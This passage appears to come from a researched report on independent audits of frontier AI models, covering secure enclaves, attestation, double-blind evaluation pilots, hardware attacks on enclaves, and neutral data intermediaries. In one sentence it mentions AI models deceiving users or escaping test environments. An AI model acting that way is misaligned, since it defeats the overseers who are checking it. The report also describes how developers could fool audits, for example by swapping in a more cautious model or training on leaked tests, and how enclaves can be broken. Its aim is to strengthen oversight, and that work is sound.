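The paper also proposes standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. A public body, modelled on the one that supervises US accounting firms, would oversee auditors. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public got a redacted one. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system but would also have to disclose their financial ties and submit to outside supervision.

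Auditors can adopt one part of this approach without waiting for a law or better technology, by reporting what they checked separately from what the company told them. Wijk and colleagues do this throughout their report. For example, they write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, then add that they saw no sign of redaction themselves.

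## Secure enclaves that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps code and data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. It could give an auditor evidence she can check herself in place of some of the developer's assurances. The developer could load its model into an enclave, the auditor could load her test, and neither would see the other's. Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 with one of its smaller Gemini models.

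### Why an auditor would hide her test

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API has to send the developer her questions. If the questions end up in training data, later models may score well only because they were trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined.

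Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could verify that a developer honours it. Test designers therefore hold back their best material. For example, OpenAI's o3 was tested on only the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, because the designers did not want to expose the fully private part to a commercial API. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

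Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. Keeping the questions secret also does not stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a company that did this with 27 private versions on a public leaderboard.

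### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses the key to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

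Encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it out, so both parties need to know which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it calculates a hash of the new layer's code, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of that code. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, and the signed report is called an attestation.

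Before the auditor sends her test, she checks three things:

- **Signature:** it leads back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
- **Freshness:** the report includes a random number she has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
- **Hashes:** they match the software she expects.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. She uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so her test can reach only the enclave that produced the report.

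A hash identifies a piece of software but does not show what it does. To find that out, the auditor needs the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time. She, or anyone she trusts, can then build the software and compare hashes. The software must also be secure while it is running. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip had signed its report.

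### Running code that both sides have approved

In a well-known puzzle, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They could agree on a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each would check the attestation and then send a number to the enclave.

An AI audit is harder because both sides may also want to hide some of their code. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the auditor's scoring code shows what she is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list could include adding two sets of numbers, but not sending data over a network. The auditor would not learn how the model works, but she would know that the hidden code could not pass on her questions.

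With OpenMined's PySyft, the process goes roughly like this:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each uploads its code and its secret material, then reads and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

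Even if an auditor's hidden code uses only permitted functions, it could use ordinary arithmetic to disguise some of the model's weights as scores. If only the auditor receives the result, the developer cannot check it before release, so the two sides need to agree on its size and format in advance.

### Whom both sides still have to trust

Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secrets leak, an attacker could forge attestations. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so nobody else can rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues reply that these layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard to target a single customer, and that users can refuse outdated versions. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests in enclaves, also acknowledges this dependence on hardware companies.

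The rest of the software needs inspection, because a flaw in any layer could expose the secrets. The security firm NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, a different Google system, and did not cover the underlying enclave platform. Few auditors could afford such a review for a single audit, so most would rely on someone else's.

An auditor may also use an outside service to verify the attestation. A dishonest service could approve a false attestation, so she has to trust whoever runs the service or verify the attestation herself.

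According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees. This is more reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the audit than when it also built the model.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined tested the procedure with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

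Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the computation.

Two organisations with real secrets to protect would probably take much longer than the 2024 pilot did, since nobody had much reason to argue over GPT-2. In 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues still described legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The pilot also let the researcher see the model's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model might not allow.

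### Testing Gemini with secret questions

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had taken part in a test with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

AVERI used questions held in reserve from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, in a machine whose Intel processor also encrypted its memory. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the replies and judged them itself.

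Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores or running times, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how the model performed. It also admits three important limits:

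- **Hidden code:** Gemini depends on some of Google's own functions, which would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or restrict it all to the permitted list. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- **Software builds:** outsiders cannot independently reproduce Google's builds of the enclave's operating system, because they require private signing keys. The source code is public, and outsiders have validated the build process.
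- **Verification:** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud operator and the verifier. The pilot still protected well against accidents, such as a question ending up in an ordinary log and later in training data, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat. It was probably better than relying on a contract alone, but the paper's claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for a setup that required so much trust in Google.

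### Whether the auditor tested the right model

An auditor might want proof that her questions stayed secret, that the agreed code ran, and that the model inside the enclave was the one customers use. Attestation supports the first two claims, but it doesn't show which model was tested, because its hashes cover the software and the developer loads the weights later as data. A developer could therefore load a more cautious version of its model without changing any of the hashes.

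Other methods could fill some of this gap, though none provides everything.

| Method | Keeps the test secret | Shows that the agreed code ran | Links the audited model to the public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | Yes, if no code inside can send the test out | Yes | No |
| Hash of the weights | No | No, but shows which weights it used | Only if the public service checks the same hash |
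| Fingerprint | Only if the auditor uses other questions for it | No | Gives evidence, but not proof |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Only for public replies that come with a proof |

The developer would publish a hash of the weights before the audit. This is called a commitment, because the developer could not realistically find different weights with the same hash. The program in the enclave would hash the weights it received and include that hash in the result. Two auditors could then tell whether they had tested the same model.

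To extend this to the public service, the developer could run it in enclaves that check the same hash. But the replies can also depend on things other than the weights, such as hidden instructions, safety filters and the way the software chooses each word. Developers may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if it barely affects the replies.

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs that helps to identify it. An auditor could send the same harmless questions to the model in the enclave and, from an ordinary account, to the public service, then compare the word probabilities. The ellipsoid that Finlayson and colleagues proposed is a more exact version of this idea. Both methods require the public service to reveal enough of its probabilities. With recomputation, one of the subjects of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the auditor could instead take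 a random sample of replies from the public service and check whether the model in the enclave produces the same ones.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which the developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data include certain copyrighted works, and the developer returns an answer and a proof that the answer is correct.

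Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. These 2024 figures are for models far smaller than a modern chatbot, so they are weak evidence of what the same proofs would cost for a leading language model.

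The system also reveals the model's architecture and, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, lets the developer see the whole audit. An auditor who wants to keep the test questions secret would still need an enclave or something similar.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

Neither pilot released activations from a proprietary model. GPT-2 is public, and the Gemini test returned only written replies. Trask, Messing and colleagues believe theirs was the first test to protect both a leading developer's private model and another organisation's private questions, so it seems unlikely that an earlier enclave test released activations from such a model.

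An auditor who wanted only probe scores would still need a way to refer to a layer without learning the model's architecture. OpenMined has been working on deferred execution for this purpose, in which the auditor writes instructions without seeing the model and the software later runs them on it.

The developer would also have to accept results based on activations. Letting the auditor keep the written replies to herself is fairly safe for the weights, since any customer can get replies. Scores from activations are riskier because hidden code could use them to leak secrets. The developer could therefore limit the scores' total size and ask to see them without the questions, which would tell it little about the test.

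### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on enclaves, called TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device placed between a machine's memory and its socket. Current chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way if the key is the same, so an attacker watching the encrypted memory can notice when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets. Fixing this requires hardware changes.

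TEE.fail extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). An attacker with such a key might be able to pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. The Gemini pilot used the same Intel technology, though there is no sign that anyone attacked the pilot.

*TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks require physical access, so machines in guarded data centres are safer. Guards protect a developer from thieves, but if the developer employs them, they do not help an auditor whose main worry is the developer. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host for that auditor.

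The developer has more to lose from such a choice. If the auditor's questions leak, she can write new ones, but a stolen copy of the weights could be useful for years. A developer may therefore insist on its own data centre even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret, so an attacker who had it could falsely certify that the chip's software was up to date. Refusing outdated versions would then no longer protect the auditor.

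### Models that need many machines

The H100 in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need at least 25 such chips for its weights alone, spread over several machines. The auditor would need attestations for all of them, and the machines would have to exchange activations over encrypted connections.

Encryption hides the content of these exchanges but not their timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing could reveal proprietary information about the model, such as how the developer divided it among the chips. They also say researchers still need to work out how to schedule such large jobs, track their progress and share the cost.

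Enclaves slow an H100's calculations by less than 5%, according to an NVIDIA figure cited in both pilots' accounts. The slowdown could be greater on a cluster, where every exchange between machines needs encryption too. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters as their next milestone. Using enclaves to audit the largest models, which auditors often most want to test, will depend on reaching it.

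## Neutral bodies that hold sensitive assets for outside researchers

In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification service, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing. They could have relied on Google less if a neutral intermediary had taken over some of this work. A neutral intermediary is a body that hosts an asset or decides who can access it, but neither owns nor analyses it.

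People often merge the roles of holding the asset, deciding who may use it, and checking what leaves, but each protects an auditor against something different. An independent holder stops the owner from quietly altering the asset. An independent decision-maker can approve a question the owner dislikes, and an independent checker can release a result the owner would prefer to withhold as confidential.

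Four existing services divide these roles differently. CASD, France's secure data access centre, hosts records for dozens of owners. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project decides who may study companies' clinical trials. ASIAS, a US aviation safety programme, pools data from competing airlines. OpenSAFELY leaves patients' records where they are.

| Service | Who holds the asset | Who decides on access | Who checks what leaves |
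|---|---|---|---|
| CASD | CASD, which receives a copy | Public authorities, with the owner's consent | Usually CASD's staff, under the owner's rules |
| YODA, for Johnson & Johnson | A secure platform that the company licenses | Yale | The platform blocks downloads of patients' data, and Yale receives papers before publication |
| ASIAS | MITRE, a non-profit | A board from government and industry | MITRE, under the board's rules |
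| OpenSAFELY | The companies that supply doctors' record systems | NHS England | Checkers led by the Bennett Institute |

### CASD, a shared host for many owners

A French economist who wants to link tax returns to unemployment records can do so from her own desk through CASD, which sends her a small locked-down computer called the SD-Box. She logs in with a smart card and a fingerprint, and can see the records on CASD's servers but can't print, copy or download them. Because researchers can see the records, CASD is a remote research data centre rather than a strict code-to-data system.

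INSEE, France's national statistics office, set up CASD in 2010. It is now a public consortium whose members include INSEE, the Banque de France and several universities and research bodies. According to *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*, by CASD's director, Gadouche (2019), a committee that includes data owners and researchers gives an opinion on each project, then the National Archives or, for tax data, the budget minister decides. The department that produced the data must also agree.

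The owners also set the confidentiality rules for results. According to CASD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025), most of them have every file checked by CASD's staff, who checked about 5,700 in 2024. Other owners, including some that supply health data, allow automatic release, in which researchers receive their files once they declare that they have followed the rules. CASD keeps a copy of these files for five years so it can check them later. Gadouche says the checks cover only confidentiality, not the quality of the research.

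Data owners pay no joining fee or running costs to CASD. They share one secure system instead of each building their own, and CASD handles most of the contracts with researchers. Users pay for access, and the state provided an early grant of €4 million. CASD's 2024 budget was nearly €6 million, almost half of it for staff.

A shared host also lets researchers combine records from several owners. The share of CASD's projects that did this rose from 16% in 2013 to two thirds by 2024, according to CASD (2025). CASD had about 720 projects in 2024. By mid-2026 it listed 581 data sources.

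This strong record is little evidence of how CASD would handle a hostile audit. CASD protects data owners from careless researchers very well, but it was not designed to protect researchers from a reluctant owner. Each owner can refuse a project, and INSEE is a founder and member of CASD as well as a major owner of the data.

Meta's use of CASD comes closer to an audit. In 2023 Meta, which was looking for an independent European organisation, signed a contract with CASD for access to Facebook data. Talks were under way to create a separate body to review researchers' requests, while CASD would provide the secure system. A second contract, in 2024, covered up to seven projects using Instagram data. But a host still depends on the owner to send complete data. If CASD had hosted the dataset Facebook supplied through Social Science One, half the American users would still have been missing.

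### YODA, a decision-maker that need not hold the data

YODA began with a Medtronic product, a protein that helps bones fuse after spinal surgery. Critics had said that company-funded studies understated its harms. In 2011 Medtronic agreed to pay for two independent analyses of all its trials of the product, published and unpublished, and to let Yale commission them. The results appeared in 2013, and one team found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft.

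Other researchers could then ask for the data. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports only four requests, all of which YODA approved. None came after January 2014, and Medtronic stopped sharing the data in 2015.

Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 with a much larger collection of trials. YODA insists on full authority over the release of data, including the criteria for access and the final decision on each request. Johnson & Johnson likewise says that Yale's reviewers decide and that the company then makes the data accessible. Researchers usually analyse the records on the licensed platform and can't download them.

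The company reviews each request without knowing who sent it. It checks whether the data exist in a usable form and whether someone is already doing a similar analysis. YODA publishes the company's assessment. A developer could likewise give useful technical advice on an audit proposal without learning whether it came from a friendly auditor or a well-known critic.

By August 2018 YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, though 36 needed revision. The other ten were still under review, withdrawn or closed. These figures were reported by people involved in the work, as Ross and colleagues include YODA's founders and employees of both companies. The figures also don't show what would happen if YODA approved a study that the company supplying the data strongly opposed.

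Johnson & Johnson has more control over which trials people can request. Researchers had asked about 207 trials that YODA did not yet list, and 83 of them were unavailable. Some were still running or had only just finished, some fell outside the agreement, and in 11 cases a partner company had not agreed to share. Researchers also may not use the data in lawsuits and must tell the company about any notable safety findings. An AI developer could likewise let a neutral body decide on every request while keeping its most worrying model off the list.

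The companies pay all the costs, and researchers pay nothing. This keeps access open to people without grants, but the project depends on companies' willingness to continue. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* reports more than 500 available trials and 215 publications as of January 2026. It names only two current partners, Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, its former consumer health business. After more than a decade, YODA has shown that the arrangement works but has not persuaded many companies to join.

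### ASIAS, a pool of competitors' safety data

Airlines collect huge amounts of data from flight recorders, as well as voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. Suppose one airline finds that three in 1,000 of its landings at an airport begin too fast or too high. It can't tell from its own data whether its pilots need training or the airport has an awkward approach. If the rate for all airlines there is also three in 1,000, the airport is the more likely cause.

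The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme in 2007 to make such comparisons possible. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the pooled data. It removes details that identify airlines and crews. A board with members from the FAA and the industry approves the studies, and the FAA pays for the central system.

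Airlines joined because they could compare themselves with the rest of the industry without showing their records to rivals or giving the regulator grounds to punish them. Through the board, they kept a say in what MITRE may study. US law also protects voluntarily supplied information from public disclosure.

The same promises limit what outsiders can learn. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general complained that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. The system can reveal a danger that many airlines share, but the public would not learn from it that one airline is worse than the others.

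AI developers could use a similar arrangement to pool reports of models deceiving their users or escaping test environments. A neutral analyst might see that several companies had the same problem before any of them realised it was common. But an auditor who wants to publish a finding about a named developer needs a different arrangement.

### OpenSAFELY, where the records stay put

The Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY works* traces the platform's design to alarm over earlier schemes that copied patients' records into a central database. That alarm led three million people to opt out of having their records used in research. OpenSAFELY leaves the records in the data centres that already held them, and doctors' practices remain legally responsible for them.

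The companies that run those data centres helped to build the platform, and they did not have to give a copy of the records to Oxford or anyone else. NHS England and research charities, including Wellcome, have paid for much of the work.

The arrangement depends on trusting the companies that hold the patient records to run the Bennett Institute's software faithfully. That trust is reasonable because few of the studies concern those companies. An AI developer would have a stronger motive to interfere with audits of its own models.

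### Who could host a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. A government institute, a university, a non-profit auditor or a commercial cloud could in principle host one for auditors. The table compares them as hosts of a private model, though some do not currently have that role.

| Host | Who would pay | Who would bear the loss from a theft | Hardware and security |
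|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, where the law or a contract allows a claim | Access to large computers, and to the state's security services |
| University facility | Research grants | The university, up to its insurance and assets | Can serve large models, but mainly for open research |
| Non-profit auditor | Donors, or fees from developers | In practice the developer, because the auditor could not pay | Usually too little of both |
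| Commercial cloud | Whoever rents the machines | Mostly the developer, because contracts cap the cloud's liability | The strongest on both |

The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department. Britain has enough public computing power, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, a supercomputer with more than 5,000 AI chips. But a computer shared by hundreds of research groups is a poor place to keep weights that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. A developer that suspected the government would want to use its model as well as test it would also be reluctant to deposit the weights, however good the security.

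The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led from Northeastern University in Boston, is the closest thing to a public facility for white-box research. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million. A researcher uses her own computer to write code that reads or changes a model's activations. NDIF runs the code on a shared copy of the model and returns the values she asked for. She can therefore study a model with hundreds of billions of weights without owning the machines to run it.

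NDIF shows that probing, patching and steering can work remotely for many users at once. But it serves openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, so it has no reason to stop users from taking away raw activations. Serving a private model would require vetting, output limits and a record of every answer, which matter little for a public one. Adding them would change NDIF greatly and probably make it slower.

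A non-profit such as METR or Apollo knows what to test, but it would not be neutral, because it would be both the host and the analyst. It would also have to pay for extra machines and guards. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on funding auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The cost of a secure data centre would make them more dependent, unless a government or a large donor paid it.

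Commercial clouds have the fewest practical problems. Amazon and Google already host Anthropic's models, and Microsoft hosts OpenAI's, so an audit there might not require sending the weights to a new organisation. But all three have invested in the developer whose models they host, and Google also builds rival models, which makes them less neutral. A cloud with no stake in the developer would be a better choice if it could meet the same security standard.

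### What secure hosting would cost

To host data carefully, CASD applies more than 700 security measures, pays outsiders to attack its defences, and uses no subcontractors who could reach the data. Its 2024 report describes a machine with two H100 chips for demanding projects. Holding a model with a trillion weights would take 25 of these chips. At an assumed €25,000 each, they would cost €625,000, more than the roughly €500,000 CASD spends on equipment in a year.

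Liability for stolen model weights could cost a neutral body more than the chips. If a developer valued its weights at €1 billion and demanded full compensation for a theft, the claim would equal about 167 years of CASD's budget. No university or non-profit could sensibly sign a contract that exposed it to such a claim. Standard cloud contracts usually limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, and a US government agency can be sued only where Congress has allowed it.

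Insurance may not fill the gap, because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to approve or reject these requests. It also proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. This could protect a careful host from a ruinous claim, but the developer would still bear the loss. Compensating the developer would not help people harmed by misuse of the stolen model.

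### The danger of a second copy

A developer can object that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose the developer's own site has a 1% chance of a successful theft each year, and the intermediary's has a 5% chance because it has less money and experience. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one site is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.06

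or 6%, about six times the original risk. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds whenever the new site is much weaker than the old one. Developers already keep copies in several data centres, so one more at an equally secure site would matter less.

A deposited copy also goes out of date. Tax records for 2019 don't change, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A host would need a new copy after every significant update, and each transfer would be another opportunity for theft.

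An intermediary can avoid both problems by approving requests and checking results without holding the sensitive assets. YODA decides on access to trial data on a platform that Johnson & Johnson pays for, and OpenSAFELY's checkers review results from machines that other companies own. In a model audit, the weights could stay with the developer or its usual cloud provider while a neutral body approved the questions, read the code and reviewed the results. If exports were limited to 100 MB, a dishonest reviewer could leak that much, but not the full two terabytes of weights.

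Letting a neutral body decide would deal with unfair refusals and redactions, at least if the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions. It would not stop the developer from running the code on a better-behaved model than the one being audited. To prevent this, the neutral body would need either attestation, with a hash of the weights fixed in advance, or its own staff present when the code runs.

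It makes most sense for a neutral body to hold a copy when the evidence might disappear. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved, and nobody outside the company could test it. A neutral body could have kept the encrypted file while OpenAI kept the key. A thief who broke into only one of them could not have used the model, and OpenAI could not have deleted or altered the only copy. OpenAI could still have refused to hand over the key, so the agreement would have to say when it must hand it over.

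### Replacing trusted organisations with hardware

OpenMined argues that trusted intermediaries are too scarce to rely on. Its example is a study that needs data from a hospital and a bank. Both must trust the intermediary, which must also understand medicine and banking well enough to know which uses of the data are acceptable. But organisations with that knowledge usually work in one of those industries and may have a conflict of interest. Each additional participant makes a suitable intermediary harder to find, and a study of how AI affects people's health, finances and education could need many participants.

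OpenMined would instead use a secure enclave with software that lets each participant veto any use of its own data, so the participants don't have to find an organisation they all trust.

CASD is good evidence that trusted hosts can serve more owners than this argument implies, since it holds tax, health, justice and business records and most of its projects combine several sources. But most of those owners are French public bodies under the same government, with laws that encourage sharing. Frontier AI is closer to OpenMined's example, because the people who understand the models best have often worked for the developers, and the companies with the best data centres have often invested in those developers.

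An enclave can take over much of the work of holding sensitive assets, and some of the checking when the results are simple. People still have to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether a redaction is fair. OpenMined's design leaves those decisions to the participants and gives each one a veto. This suits a hospital and a bank cooperating on a study, but in an audit the developer would be one of the participants and could veto the audit.
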